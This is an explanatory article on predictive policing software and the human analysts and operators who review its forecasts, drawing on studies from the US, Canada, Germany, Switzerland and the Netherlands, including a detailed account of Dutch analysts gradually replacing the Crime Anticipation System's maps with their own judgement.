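# Human review of policing algorithms: the analyst's role, and what happens when officers and the system disagree

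## What do policing algorithms produce, and who handles the output before an officer acts?

Predictive policing uses statistical models of past data to forecast where crime will occur or who will be involved in it, in order to direct police work. It builds on a well-established finding in criminology that a few places and a small share of people account for much of the crime. Police acted on this long before they had software. The criminologist Jerry Ratcliffe argued at a workshop, recorded in the National Academies' *Place-Based Predictive Policing* (2025), that a sergeant who sent extra officers to streets known for crime was also forecasting. Police began using computer models for part of this job in about 2009, when the US National Institute of Justice funded seven police agencies to develop them, according to a history by the R Street Institute, an American think tank.

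### Squares and scores

The software produces two kinds of output. The first, a place-based prediction, is a forecast that a type of crime is more likely in a given small area and period, usually shown as a map with coloured squares. PredPol, which became the most widely used product in the United States, drew boxes of about 500 feet by 500 feet, each for a particular shift and type of crime. A rival, HunchLab, added a ranked list of the crimes that might happen inside the box, for example robbery at 60% and homicide at 1%.

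A person-based risk score estimates the chance that a given person will offend, reoffend or be harmed. The officer sees a number, a position on a list or a colour. Chicago's Strategic Subject List scored residents from 0 to 500 and covered likely victims of shootings as well as likely shooters. Another product, Beware, returned green, yellow or red for any person or address that a department looked up. *Stuck in a Pattern* (Robinson and Koepke, 2016), a survey of these tools for the policy group Upturn, found that published sources did not make clear what Beware's scores were supposed to measure.

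The models can be fairly simple. PredPol adapted one from seismology, which assumes that a burglary, like an earthquake, makes another more likely nearby and soon after. Risk terrain modelling scores places by physical features such as bus stops, liquor stores and vacant buildings, so it can flag a place where nobody has yet reported a crime. Some scores for people are just points added together. *5 Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing*, by Purves, Davis and Gilbert, describes how the sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, gave people points for being arrested or suspected, and more points for appearing in five or more crime reports, including as a witness or victim.

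### Where such systems are in use

Robinson and Koepke found that by 2016 at least 20 of the 50 largest US police forces had used a predictive system, and at least 11 more were exploring one. Many forces later gave theirs up. Chicago retired its list in 2019, after the city's inspector general criticised unreliable scores and poorly trained staff. In 2020 Los Angeles dropped PredPol, and Santa Cruz, California, where the company began, became the first US city to ban predictive policing. Oakland's city council voted for a ban in January 2021. In Pasco County, deputies repeatedly visited people on the sheriff's list, often at night. That programme ended for good in 2024, when the sheriff's office settled a civil-rights suit and acknowledged that it had violated residents' constitutional rights.

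The Dutch police also withdrew a score meant to predict who would become violent in August 2023, citing doubts about its usefulness (NL Times, 2023). They phased out their nationwide map of crime risk from December 2025, according to its entry in the government's Algorithm Register, *Crime Anticipation System (CAS)*.

Stand-alone prediction products have mostly disappeared. In July 2026 the R Street Institute judged that prediction had moved into broader suites of police software, which vendors now sell under labels such as "data fusion" and "real-time intelligence". One of those vendors, SoundThinking, took over the clients of Geolitica, formerly PredPol. SoundThinking (2025) announced that the number of customers for its patrol-planning product, ResourceRouter, had more than doubled in 2024. Prediction is also used outside local forces. Techdirt's *predictive policing* page relayed a finding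 by the news site 404 Media in September 2026 that US Border Patrol units analyse people's financial activity and pass leads to local police, who then pull drivers over. Nobody has an exact count of American users, partly because departments publicise so little about these tools.

Britain is still developing predictive policing tools. Amnesty International UK reported in February 2025 that at least 33 UK forces had used them, 32 for places and 11 for individuals. That August, the government commissioned an interactive crime map of England and Wales with an initial £4 million. Prototypes were due by April 2026 and full operation by 2030, according to the UK government's *AI to help police catch criminals before they strike*. Sir Andy Marsh, head of the College of Policing, has named "predictive analytics" as one of three major uses of AI in policing (McCaffrey, 2026, *Police chiefs could trial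 'Minority Report policing' to identify and catch criminals*). Day-to-day police AI in Britain is more clerical. A government whip's February 2026 letter to the House of Lords gave transcription, redaction and the sorting of crime reports as examples of current use, but did not mention crime forecasting (Katz, 2026, *Crime and Policing Bill*).

### From a crime report to a patrol car

A hypothetical case shows who handles a forecast before an officer acts on it. On Monday, a family comes home to a broken window and calls the police, and an officer files a burglary report.

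People shape the forecast before the model runs. Residents decide whether to report a crime, and those in some neighbourhoods call the police less readily than others. For offences such as vandalism or prostitution, the record depends heavily on where officers were already patrolling. The force or the vendor also decides which crimes to forecast and which records to use. Ratcliffe's group, for example, kept arrest data out of its Philadelphia model because arrests partly reflect what the police chose to do.

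Overnight, the model recalculates the risk for every square in the city and marks the family's block red for Tuesday evening. The map goes first to an analyst, a police employee who interprets crime data and forecasts for managers and patrols. The analyst may know that detectives arrested the burglar at noon and take the block off the list of high-risk squares. The Dutch police call this role "intelligence officer", and their analysts combined risk maps with other police information to produce deployment advice.

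The analyst may also add a square. Purves and Jenkins (2023), in *A Machine Learning Evaluation Framework for Place-based Algorithmic Patrol Management*, discuss whether software should let analysts or officers place an "ad hoc box" on the map. A force can have good reason to add one when it has information missing from the model's data, such as news of a festival or word of a coming gang reprisal. But someone could also abuse the feature by leaving a box permanently on an apartment building out of mere suspicion. Striking out a square and adding one are both overrides, meaning decisions by a person to depart from what the system recommends.

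The manager who plans the shift then decides whether to send a car to the square. Purves and colleagues distinguish two points at which a force can use the forecast. It can use it at the outset to divide patrols among whole districts, or it can divide them on other grounds and use the forecast only to pick a block within each district. If the data are skewed against poor or minority neighbourhoods, the first method can shift police across the entire city because of that skew. The second limits the damage, unless the managers' own choice of districts was biased.

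The patrol officer is the last to receive the forecast, and how officers act on it matters. In an experiment in Philadelphia in 2015 and 2016, some officers heard about the predicted areas at roll call and kept an eye on them when their other duties allowed, according to CrimeSolutions' *Philadelphia (PA) Predictive Policing Experiment (3PE)*, an entry in a US Justice Department database. Other areas got a marked or an unmarked car. Property crime fell by 31% where the marked cars went, though Ratcliffe, who worked on the study, cautioned that this came to about three crimes over three months in three patrolled grids. The researchers found no difference in violent crime.

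Officers use discretion in deciding what to do on arrival. Discretion is the freedom the law and the organisation leave an officer to choose whether and how to act. PredPol left officers a great deal of discretion. Police Magazine reported that the company recommended spending 5% to 15% of a shift in the red boxes, and that each officer could decide what to do there.

Any of these three people could have stopped Tuesday's forecast. Police forces call this having a human in the loop, meaning that a system's output takes effect only after a person has considered and approved it. Person-based scores can go through a similar review. In Pasco County, district analysts reviewed the points before designating anyone a "prolific offender". The programme still ended in an admission of rights violations, so an analyst's review is little guarantee that people's rights will be respected.

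Some products make it easy to leave the analyst out. PredPol was designed for patrol officers to log in and open the map themselves. The sales listing for Motorola's *CommandCentral Predictive* recommended it for agencies without a crime analyst and promised daily predictions "delivered directly to officers". ResourceRouter sends out assignments every day by shift and beat. SoundThinking advertises that there is "no need to depend solely on roll call or supervisor reminders", which would reduce the manager's role too. But ResourceRouter's App Store listing describes analysts and supervisors reviewing the assignments the software generates. Both descriptions can be accurate, because each department decides how to use the tool. The police chief of East Chicago, Indiana, has praised ResourceRouter for helping to fill the gap after the department lost 45% of its manpower. A department that short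 of staff could easily be tempted to skip the review, and the officer in the car may then be the only person who considers an assignment before acting on it.

### Why a good forecast is wrong most of the time

A burglary on a particular block on a particular evening is rare. In a hypothetical city of 10,000 squares, with burglaries in 20 of them on a typical evening, a square picked at random has a 0.2% chance of being one of the 20. In this example, the software marks 200 squares, and 10 of the 20 burglaries happen inside them.

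This would be an impressive forecast. A marked square would be 25 times as likely to have a burglary as the average square, and by watching 2% of the city, the police would cover half of the evening's burglaries. Yet 190 of the 200 marked squares would have no burglary, which makes the hit rate 5%. The hit rate is the share of positive predictions, by a system or a person, that come true.

Marking fewer squares could raise the hit rate but miss more burglaries. If the software marked only the 20 riskiest squares and 3 of them had burglaries, the hit rate would rise to 15%, but 17 burglaries would fall outside the marked area instead of 10. Statistics cannot determine which error is worse. Purves and Jenkins point out that a forecast that overstates crime sends police where nobody needs them and risks mistaken stops and arrests, while one that understates it leaves people without protection.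 Rare crimes are also hard to forecast because a model needs a minimum number of past cases to find any pattern. Forces sometimes group similar crimes to get enough cases, but this risks combining offences with different causes.

Amnesty International UK criticised a West Midlands Police tool that forecast knife crime and serious violence, on the grounds that it was wrong 8 times out of 10. That is a hit rate of 20%, four times that of the impressive tool in the invented city. Judging the West Midlands tool also requires knowing how often violence broke out in comparable areas it did not mark. A 2023 analysis of roughly 23,600 Geolitica predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, found that they almost never matched reported crime. That record is harder to defend, because officers who follow such predictions gain almost nothing for their time, even if the predictions beat chance. Any hit rate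 can also understate a tool's accuracy, because a patrol that scares off a burglar makes a correct forecast look like a miss.

### Two problems

The first problem is that an analyst may pass every square along without really checking the forecasts. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without enough checking even when other evidence contradicts it, might be one reason. Robinson and Koepke warned early on that people without technical training tend to overrate the accuracy and objectivity of computer output. A different failure is selective adherence, which means following a system's advice mainly when it matches what one already believes. An officer who does this may override the system often and look independent, while accepting mainly the forecasts that confirm existing suspicions. The number of overrides, high or low, is therefore weak evidence of whether anyone is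 checking.

The second question is who should decide when a person and the system disagree. In the invented city, an officer who dismissed every red square would be right 95% of the time, but a force that followed this officer's advice would lose its best guide to half the burglaries. The analyst who removed a square because the burglar was already in custody also overrode the system, with good reason. The two decisions can look the same from the outside. The R Street Institute advises agencies to use predictions to inform officers' judgement, never to replace it. Whether that makes policing more accurate depends on how often people override the system because of information it lacked, and how often they do so out of habit or prejudice.

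## What is an analyst meant to add to a prediction?

The main reason to have an analyst review a forecast before officers act on it is that people in a police station know things that are missing from the model's data. *Fairness and Accountability Design Needs for Algorithmic Support in High-Stakes Public Sector* (Veale, Van Kleek and Binns, 2018) collects several accounts of how this should work, drawn from interviews in late 2016 with 27 people in five OECD countries. Most of them built predictive models for public bodies or managed the projects. Some worked with the police, others with tax offices, justice ministries or child protection services. The researchers withheld the names of the countries to protect the interviewees, saying only that the United States was not among them.

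The head of one national project for forecasting crime by place said that intelligence officers used to spend their time making patrol maps. Software now made the maps, and the officers spent their time adding to them. They read the local news and police reports, then looked at the areas where the software predicted a lot of crime. An officer might know something about the offender behind a string of burglaries, or know that a building had become safer because the local government had just arranged for new locks. At a weekly meeting with managers and patrol officers, the intelligence officer explained what seemed to be happening and what the police should do about it.

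A modeller inside another police project said colleagues were often disappointed that the software's maps looked much like the ones they used to draw up with analysts. The modeller thought they were missing the point, since the software saved several days of work. On this view, because the maps change so little, much of the benefit of prediction software depends on what analysts do with the time it frees.

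These accounts come from interviews with people who ran the projects. Veale and colleagues took notes instead of recording, because public bodies often forbid recordings. They did not watch analysts at work or measure whether the analysts' additions made the maps more accurate. The interviews are therefore good evidence of what analysts were meant to do, but much weaker evidence of how well they did it.

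### From a red square to a patrol order

The Dutch police organise this work in three steps, but it is easier to follow as five tasks.

An analyst's simplest contribution is to discard forecasts that are out of date or could not come true. Records lag behind events, so the burglar's arrest may not be in the database yet, or the building where the burglaries happened may no longer be standing. Records can also be misleading. One police modeller told Veale and colleagues about trying to predict when the force would need the most staff for missing persons. A woman phoned whenever her child was out after 10 pm, then called back half an hour later to say that all was well. Her calls made it seem that children always went missing at ten, so the modeller removed her from the data by hand.

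Analysts also add local facts, which can raise or lower a risk. New locks make a burglary less likely, while a prolific burglar's return from prison may make one more likely in a square the software left unmarked. Sanders and Condon (2017), in *Crime analysis and cognitive effects*, interviewed 42 crime analysts in eight Canadian police services. One described a tool for adding such facts. After a few armed robberies, the analyst could draw a circle around the area and see every known offender living inside it who had a record of that crime. Analysts believed patrol officers valued these maps highly. The maps also turn a forecast about a place into a list of people to suspect, though having a record and living nearby is weak evidence against anyone.

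Working out why a square is red is harder. A regional force wanted to predict where human trafficking would happen but had very few recorded cases. Someone in its intelligence department then received a tip and looked into car washes, which the force had hardly investigated before. The model went on to predict trafficking only at car washes. The modeller told Veale and colleagues that the force had in effect built a model of where the car washes were. An analyst who knew about the tip would see that the map mainly showed where the police had looked, but one who didn't might send officers to more car washes, and their reports would strengthen the pattern.

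The right response depends on the cause. If one burglar is working the area, a detective may achieve more than a patrol car. If the doors are easy to force, better locks will help for years longer than an evening's patrol. The forecast gives only a place, a time and a type of crime, so the analyst has to identify the likely cause and suggest a response, or leave that to the manager.

Many commercial products settle the response in advance. Marciniak, in *Infrastructure shortcuts*, interviewed 18 police analysts and planners from Britain and the United States and 12 employees of prediction companies. The products' usual remedy is to send patrols to the marked areas, which leaves the management problem of producing forecasts on time, getting them to officers and making sure the officers go. PredPol made patrol management its main selling point when it renamed itself Geolitica.

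Forces have practical reasons to buy such a product. Marciniak notes that police analysts can usually build a predictive model but are not trained to maintain all the software around it, from importing records to displaying the map. One British analyst who had built his own models could update his data only at two in the morning, while a neighbouring force with investment from Microsoft and IBM could do it every five minutes. But Marciniak worries that a force that relies on a company to interpret its data may lose the ability to question or revise that interpretation.

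The analyst's last task is to cut the list to a length that patrols can handle. Veale and colleagues heard about two different rules for using such a list. In one large city, officers saw the top predictions and could choose among them, for example picking the third because they thought it the most likely. Elsewhere, a force's ethics committee advised it to work down a ranked list of vulnerable victims in order, although professional judgement could always override the system. Letting officers choose makes use of what they know and probably makes them more willing to look at the forecast, but it also lets them pass over people they would rather not deal with. A fixed order guards against that, but it repeats the model's mistakes unless someone overrides the ranking.

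Whoever receives the list also needs to know how far to trust it. A modeller who forecast road accidents for the police found that senior managers were delighted by an accuracy of almost 100%, which was that high only because very few of the 40 million records involved a crash. The hit rate was 20%. Managers understood the forecast once they were told it meant a one-in-five chance of an accident at a given spot the next day.

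### What one arrest is worth

The invented city of 10,000 squares can show how much difference a single local fact makes. Suppose the software estimates each square's risk by counting its burglaries over the last 100 evenings. The family's block has had five, so its estimated risk is 5% an evening. The map shows the 200 riskiest squares, the lowest of which has a risk of 2%.

At noon on Tuesday, detectives arrest a man who they believe committed four of the five burglaries. If they are right and nobody takes his place, the expected number of burglaries on the block falls from five in 100 evenings to one, which lowers its risk from 5% to 1%. That is still five times the city's average, but too low for the block to appear on the map.

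The software's estimate will take much longer to fall, because each old burglary stays in the count for 100 evenings. A month after the arrest, the estimate will still be about 3.8% if the five burglaries were spread evenly. The block will stay on the map for about 75 evenings, whereas an analyst who knows about the arrest can take it off that afternoon.

Whether the analyst should remove the block from the map depends on how strong the case against the man is. If there is only a 70% chance that he committed the four burglaries, the block's risk is 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 5% = 2.2%, which is high enough to keep it on the map. With these figures, the analyst needs to be more than 75% sure that he did it before removing the block. The analyst should also check whether the man had a partner who is still at large, and whether a court is likely to release him on Thursday. An analyst who removes the block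 as soon as they overhear that detectives have caught the burglar could easily make the forecast worse.

Even a correct deletion achieves little by itself. The next square on the list has a risk of just under 2%, so replacing the family's block with it lets the police cover about one more burglary every 100 evenings. To justify a salary, an analyst would have to make many such corrections or find facts that affect many squares at once, such as the arrest of a burglar who worked across a whole district.

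### Operators who check every alert

Police in Germany and Switzerland have tried a narrower version of the role with PRECOBS, a German program that forecasts home burglaries. Like PredPol, it relies on the earthquake-like pattern that criminologists call near-repeat victimisation. The software checks each newly recorded break-in for "triggers", features that suggest a professional who will return, such as the method of entry or the kind of goods stolen, and for "anti-triggers", which suggest the opposite. If the features match and the area has a history of near repeats, the software generates a seven-day alert for a circle with a 500-metre radius.

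An operator then accepts or rejects the alert, and patrols receive only accepted alerts. The interface marks missing information in yellow, triggers in blue and anti-triggers in magenta. Operators have much less time than an analyst preparing for a weekly meeting. In a six-month pilot in and around Stuttgart and Karlsruhe that began in October 2015, half of the alerts went out within about two hours of the data reaching the software.

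In interviews between 2016 and 2019, operators in German and Swiss police forces explained why they rejected alerts. Often the reason was that the break-in was not the work of the professional burglar the theory assumes. Someone had forced the door of an empty flat to have a place to sleep. A thief had taken only a games console, which suggested a personal quarrel or drugs. A former partner had fetched a television after a break-up. Operators also discounted thefts of bicycles from basements, because they did not think professionals bothered with them. If a witness had seen the burglar, some operators reasoned that he would avoid the neighbourhood for fear of being recognised.

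Operators rejected some alerts for reasons unrelated to the risk of another burglary. One operator had 20 active alerts, far more than the patrols could cover, and no criteria for ranking them, so the operator picked a few almost at random and postponed the rest. When more experienced colleagues had too many alerts, they changed the software's settings so that it would produce fewer. This kept the workload manageable, but it made the number of places officially at risk depend partly on how many cars were free.

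Operators can create alerts as well as reject them. During the pilot, operators in Stuttgart created more alerts than the software did. Across both police departments, operators forwarded 183 of 206 predictions (89%). Other German and Swiss forces reported accepting between about half and 80% of their alerts. These figures are a poor basis for ranking the forces' operators, since the forces also differed in their burglaries and settings.

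Operators' managers assured them that they were free to reject alerts, but many were uneasy about doing so. Several concluded that it was safer to accept, because the mistake would be obvious if a burglary followed a rejected alert, while accepting a doubtful one would at worst waste some of a patrol's time and might scare a burglar away. The official guidance also favored accepting, since operators were supposed to reject an alert only when they knew something that clearly contradicted it, such as an arrest not yet in the database. Yet when operators explained their decisions, they often cited a "gut feeling", which may well have been right but is difficult to defend against a calculation.

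Some forces tried to strengthen the operators' position. One required a colleague to agree to every decision, and another discussed each alert at a morning meeting. A third gave operators a checklist, with questions such as whether the burglar had entered a living area or only a cellar, whether it could have been an inside job and whether the police might already have made an arrest. A checklist gives operators reasons that others can examine later. It is less useful for unusual local facts that nobody thought to include, and supplying those facts is much of what a person is there to do.

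It is also unclear how much expertise the job takes. The vendor's training lasted two days, and forces disagreed about who should do the work. Checking a record for missing details may not require a crime analyst, but recognizing when a burglary does not fit the theory probably requires some experience of burglaries.

### Who listens to the analyst?

An analyst can do all this well and still have no effect if officers do not take analysts seriously. Many of the analysts Sanders and Condon interviewed in Canada had little standing in their organisations. Some were police officers whose superiors had moved them to a desk after an injury or a disciplinary problem, and one called the analysts' office the "penalty box". A civilian analyst recalled a boss who asked whether the job was worth paying for or was just data entry. Another interviewee complained that analysts had become "query clerks"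 because officers told them what the problem was and asked for figures to confirm it.

The effects showed in their weekly reports, where the analysts identified where crime had happened and suggested places to patrol, but did not explain why it was happening there or what officers should do about it. Managers and patrol officers worked that out themselves. Analysts should be most useful in finding causes and choosing responses, but these analysts seldom got to do either. They mostly reported on past crime, so the findings apply to prediction only indirectly. Still, an officer who regards analysts as clerks is unlikely to let one remove a square from the patrol map.

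Poor technology made matters worse. One Canadian analyst could count the car thefts between two dates but could not easily find out who committed them, because the records system did not link searches for incidents to searches for people. An analyst using that system would struggle even with the arrest in the invented city, because the calculation depends on knowing that one man committed four of the five burglaries.

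Sanders and Condon raise a further objection that would hold even if analysts had high standing and good software. Much of an analyst's local knowledge comes from police reports and "street checks", the notes that officers file about activity they find suspicious. The facts an analyst adds may come from the same officers whose habits already shaped the crime data. Officers could then receive their own suspicions back with the authority of an intelligence product. This seems a serious problem for a tip that a corner is "active" or a family is trouble. It is much less serious for reports of new locks or an arrest, which anyone can verify.

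Some working arrangements make it easier for analysts to contribute. *Organisational factors enabling intelligence-led policing in the Dutch police force*, a master's thesis (Gemke, 2017), drew on interviews with 20 people involved in policing football matches or investigating organised drug crime, and with four experts. In the interviews, face-to-face contact between analysts and the people who make operational decisions emerged as the most important factor, and housing the two groups apart as a major obstacle. Analysts also needed the trust of decision makers, enough skill to handle large amounts of data, and feedback on their work. Feedback matters a great deal for prediction, because analysts cannot learn from their mistakes if they never hear what happened in the squares they deleted. The interviews recorded what police staff thought was important and did not measure how much difference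 each factor made.

A force can install the software much faster than it can build these relationships. A modeller told Veale and colleagues that when other precincts adopted the maps, the person who reviewed them before they reached the planner was sometimes "not quite qualified enough".

The people who build the systems, meanwhile, count on someone later in the process to catch errors. For *Understanding Data Professionals in the Police*, Fest, Schäfer and colleagues (2023) interviewed 21 data professionals in the Dutch police, mainly people who develop algorithms and not the analysts who read the maps. The interviewees cared about values such as privacy and fairness, but gave various reasons why protecting those values was not quite their job. About half felt too remote from citizens to affect them. Twelve thought mistakes were acceptable in an experimental system as long as everyone knew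 it was an experiment, and some put off questions about values until a later stage. The most common reason, which 85% gave in some form, was that many people shared responsibility, since managers made some of the decisions, colleagues reviewed the code, and a human would always have the final say over the output.

That reasoning is fine if the analyst really checks. But an analyst might just as reasonably assume that specialists have tested the software, and so trust its forecasts. In the Dutch police, this would often have been too trusting. Most of the data professionals told Fest and colleagues that they had no fixed standard for how accurate a system must be before the police start using it, and one said that data scientists more or less make such standards up. Fest and colleagues recommend that police forces divide these responsibilities explicitly. An analyst would then at least know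 which errors the developers had looked for and which nobody had checked.

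## What did analysts do with the predictions in the Dutch police?

Waardenburg's *Behind the scenes of artificial intelligence* (2021), a doctoral dissertation based on 31 months of fieldwork at a Dutch police station, gives the fullest account of how analysts used crime forecasts. The Dutch police had built their own forecasting software, the Crime Anticipation System (CAS), and expected analysts to turn its maps into advice. At first, the analysts at this station copied out every forecast. By the end, they were replacing the forecasts with their own conclusions, and the managers who followed their advice did not know they were doing this.

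### How a square turned red

Police data scientists had a first version of CAS ready in 2013. They modelled it on PredPol, but national police managers wanted their own system so that they could avoid sharing sensitive data with a company and decide what went into the model. They left out data on individuals to prevent profiling. *Hotspots and Blind Spots* (Waardenburg, Sergeeva and Huysman, 2018) reports that nearly all of the country's 168 police stations used CAS by 2018.

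CAS divided the country into squares of 125 by 125 metres. For each square it used three years of history, stored as 76 rows of data, one every two weeks. Each row held 47 predictive variables. Nineteen described the residents, such as their average age, the average house price and the number of one-parent households. The other 28 described crime, such as the number of burglaries in the past two weeks and the time since the last one. Each row also recorded whether a burglary took place before the next row began, which the model had to learn to predict.

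The model was a logistic regression, a standard statistical method for outcomes that either happen or do not. It gives every variable a weight, adds up the weighted values into a score s, and converts the score into a probability p:

s = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₄₇x₄₇

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

The x's are the square's values on the 47 variables, and the b's are the weights that best fit the past data. A square appeared on the map if its probability passed a threshold, and squares with higher probabilities were darker. The software updated the data, model and maps automatically every week.

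The police advertised CAS as able to predict 40% of home burglaries and 60% of street robberies, according to *Wat is er nieuw aan het voorspellen van criminaliteit?* (Rienks and Schuilenburg, 2020). The burglary figure makes the system look more accurate than it is. It also counts burglaries in the squares next to a marked one, according to *Predictive policing: lessen voor de toekomst* (Mali, Bronkhorst-Giesen and den Hengst, 2017), an evaluation for the Dutch Police Academy. When CAS marked the riskiest 3% of squares in Amsterdam, those squares contained 13.5% of the burglaries on average, 4.5 times what chance would give. Adding the neighbouring squares raised the average to 30.6%.

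That second figure is hard to interpret because the evaluators did not know how much of the city the marked squares and their neighbours covered. Every square has eight neighbours, so 3% of the squares together with their neighbours could cover as much as 27% of the city, and 30.6% would then be barely better than chance. The true area was probably a good deal smaller, because high-risk squares tend to lie close together. The burglary percentages are shares of the burglaries, not of the marked squares, so none of them is a hit rate.

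### Three steps on paper

The evaluators studied a national pilot that ran from October 2015 to the end of January 2016 in four police teams: Enschede, Groningen-Noord, Hoorn, and Hoefkade in The Hague. Each team received a map for the coming two weeks and an advance map for six weeks ahead. An analyst was supposed to "enrich" the forecasts before managers used them, but nobody had specified what enriching them involved.

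The analysts mostly looked up earlier burglaries in the areas CAS had marked and attached the addresses, times, methods, loot and any descriptions of the burglars. They did this largely to confirm the forecasts, which they distrusted even though they found them unsurprising. This was a weak check, because CAS had built its forecasts from the same past burglaries, so looking them up could hardly contradict it. Mali and colleagues also doubted that the analysts' own judgement deserved more trust than the software, since planning patrols from old crime records is an informal version of what CAS did explicitly.

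Staff had more trust in what they called the corridor information system, meaning what colleagues tell each other in passing. Little of this information reached the enriched forecasts. Only the analysts in Hoorn regularly used what neighbourhood officers knew, and collecting it took so long that they could do it only for the map six weeks ahead.

The evaluators therefore recommended a fixed process with three steps:

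- **Actualise:** adjust the forecast to recent local events, such as an arrest.
- **Interpret:** add context, for example that burglars in the neighbourhood have been using a particular method for weeks, and which known offenders use it.
- **Explain:** work out why this place has a higher risk at this time.

The pilot teams had hardly tried to explain anything, so their work orders consisted mainly of extra patrols at the places and times on the map. Even these patrols were hard to arrange. Managers in Groningen-Noord tried to move staff to the late shift, when the forecast risk was highest, but the planners refused to break the rules on working hours and the officers rejected the new roster.

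The evaluators did not expect analysts to learn the new process without help. The analysts had modest tools and little interest in doing more analysis. They often needed permission or help to go beyond their usual analysis, and their superiors did not necessarily appreciate the extra work.

The crime figures showed no sign that the pilot worked. Compared with the same months a year earlier, the monthly number of burglaries fell by an average of 8.9% in Enschede, 7.8% in Groningen-Noord and 5.2% in Hoorn, and rose by 8.6% in Hoefkade. Nationally it fell by 13.9%. Four teams and a few months are too little to rule out an effect, and the evaluators said beforehand that they could not prove whether there was one. Nearly 80% of the staff who answered a survey thought predictive policing was relevant to their work, but only 13% would really have missed the information. The evaluators nonetheless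 wrote that the question was no longer whether the police should introduce it, but how. According to Waardenburg, the test was seen as a success, which fits the enthusiasm inside the police better than it fits these figures.

### Copying out the map

Waardenburg followed a department of about 15 analysts in a large Dutch city from October 2016 to April 2019. She observed their work for 565 hours and held 33 formal interviews with analysts, data scientists, managers and patrol officers. She usually sat at a desk next to the analysts and wrote down how they used CAS. She eventually did some of the database searches herself and showed new analysts how the system worked. She and her colleagues Marleen Huysman and Anastasia Sergeeva later published the study in a journal as *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King*, which describes three successive roles for the analysts: messenger,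 interpreter and curator. The names below are the study's pseudonyms.

The analysts had little standing at first. Before CAS, they looked up crime numbers and suspects' details for colleagues who lacked access to the databases. Dennis, the lead developer of CAS, told Waardenburg and colleagues that the analysts would print what they found, "put a staple in it and give it to their boss".

As messengers, analysts passed the forecasts on to managers, who did not look at the map themselves and asked for a weekly overview. The map showed one four-hour block at a time, and a week has 42 of these. The station received forecasts for four types of crime, so an analyst had to choose a time block from a menu 168 times and type every coloured square into a Word document to make one overview. One analyst recalled that doing this really well took a day or two. The finished list contained about 28 time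 slots and 56 places.

Nobody who handled this list had judged whether its forecasts made sense. The analysts were afraid of leaving out one that might come true, and one of them assumed that the managers probably knew what was behind the predictions, which they did not. The data scientists thought that analysts did not need to understand the model. The analysts seem to have doubted themselves more than they trusted CAS, although their behavior looks like automation bias from the outside. The lists had little effect because the managers found them too long. Rudy, one of the managers, said that they were quick to ignore predictions that were too broad.

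### Finding reasons

Managers and data scientists told the analysts to add more meaning to the predictions. Dennis gave a burglary forecast as an example. An analyst might know that the area had a drug problem, suspect that addicts were responsible, reason that addicts seldom prepare well, and conclude that the houses must have poor locks. Each step is plausible, but the conclusion is a guess unless someone checks the locks.

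The analysts asked the data scientists for a tool that would show why CAS had marked a square. Fred, an analyst, said his advice would depend on the reason. He would recommend more patrols if past crimes had turned the square red, and better locks if the residents' wealth had. The data scientists answered that the model combined too many variables for a simple explanation. They supplied a list of the variables, but it did not show which ones mattered in a particular square.

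The analysts investigated for themselves and noticed that CAS often predicted burglaries for the morning. They found a likely reason in the police reports. People who leave home at eight and return at six in the evening to a broken window don't know when in between the burglar came, so the report gives a period from 08:00 to 18:00. The analysts concluded that CAS counted only the starting time, which would put all such burglaries in the block from 08:00 to 12:00. Spreading each burglary evenly over its ten hours would put 40% in that block, 40% in the next and 20% in the one after. If the true times were roughly evenly spread, patrols that followed the uncorrected forecast would be on the street too early for most of these burglaries.

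The analysts objected to how the times were calculated and proposed another method. Their objection was serious, but the data scientists did not address it, replying that theirs was the "only scientifically proven method". When an analyst wrote that CAS was forecasting thefts from cars in a place where cars were not allowed, Dennis answered that it was a parking area. The study does not establish which of them was right.

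The analysts made more progress with their colleagues on the street. They printed out forecasts and sat down with police officers to ask what was going on in the area. They learned that managers wanted to hear as little as possible, and cut the weekly list from about 28 time slots to five and from about 56 places to two. They also added notes on the neighbourhood, such as a nearby rehabilitation centre for former prisoners, a street of student houses or outdated locks. The managers found the shorter, annotated list far more useful.

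Two of the analysts' changes are open to criticism. One was to delete burglary forecasts when there had been no burglaries the week before. Forecasts are most valuable when they mark places officers would not have picked from the previous week's reports, and this rule removed those forecasts. This comes close to selective adherence, because the remaining forecasts were mainly ones the police would have believed anyway.

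Analysts also added suspects to the predictions. Rudy had told them that the forecasts would start to make sense if they "dared to add suspects". Joey, an analyst, said that when CAS marked the same place for weeks, he checked whether one suspect was active there. If so, he could attach a name, a photograph and perhaps the man's usual method. The police had kept individuals out of the model to prevent profiling, but the analysts added them afterwards. There can be good grounds for naming a suspect in a particular case, but this practice, like the Canadian analysts' maps of known offenders, turns a forecast about a place into suspicion of a person.

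### Replacing the system

By this time the analysts regularly had about 20 minutes at the start of management meetings to present their advice. They still could not explain many of the forecasts. The head of their department, Rick, suggested that they rely on their own expertise instead, because "human intelligence is by definition smarter than algorithmic systems".

The analysts asked the local IT desk for an Excel tool that stored police reports, let them label the reports, and showed patterns in past crimes. It also calculated the likely times of burglaries from the whole period given in each report, a correction the data scientists had turned down. The tool had no learning algorithm and made no predictions, so the analysts looked at the patterns and decided for themselves where crime was likely to occur next. One analyst, Louisa, spent a long time one Sunday reading and labelling reports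 of car burglaries until she saw a connection between them.

At the curator stage, the analysts had stopped translating the forecasts and were choosing what the managers would see. They sometimes consulted CAS after forming their own judgement. Wendy, another analyst, said that they would already see a problem, check it against CAS, and note that CAS supported their judgement. A forecast used this way is unlikely to change anyone's mind.

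The managers did not hear about these choices. Rick told his staff not to mention them, since managers needed a clear recommendation and not an account of the tools behind it. The managers had encouraged this silence by looking at their phones during the analysts' presentations, ignoring the handouts and then mostly following the analysts' advice. The analysts cut the presentation to a single slide with a short piece of advice and no source. One slide recommended testing drivers for alcohol and drugs on weekend nights, mainly at certain locations.

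### Could anyone have said why?

Waardenburg attributes the switch mainly to the opacity of machine learning. She says the analysts could learn what police work required but met an "impassable" boundary when they tried to learn how the algorithm reached its results. That claim seems too strong for a logistic regression, which she calls relatively basic and simple.

In such a model each variable adds its own amount to the score, so software can list the largest amounts for any square. In an invented example, a square's score starts at −5. Recent burglaries add 1.4, known suspects living nearby add 0.4, and the residents' characteristics add 0.2. The score is then −3, which corresponds to a probability of 4.7%. Without the recent burglaries, the score would be −4.4 and the probability 1.2%. An analyst who saw these amounts would know that the recent burglaries had turned the square red.

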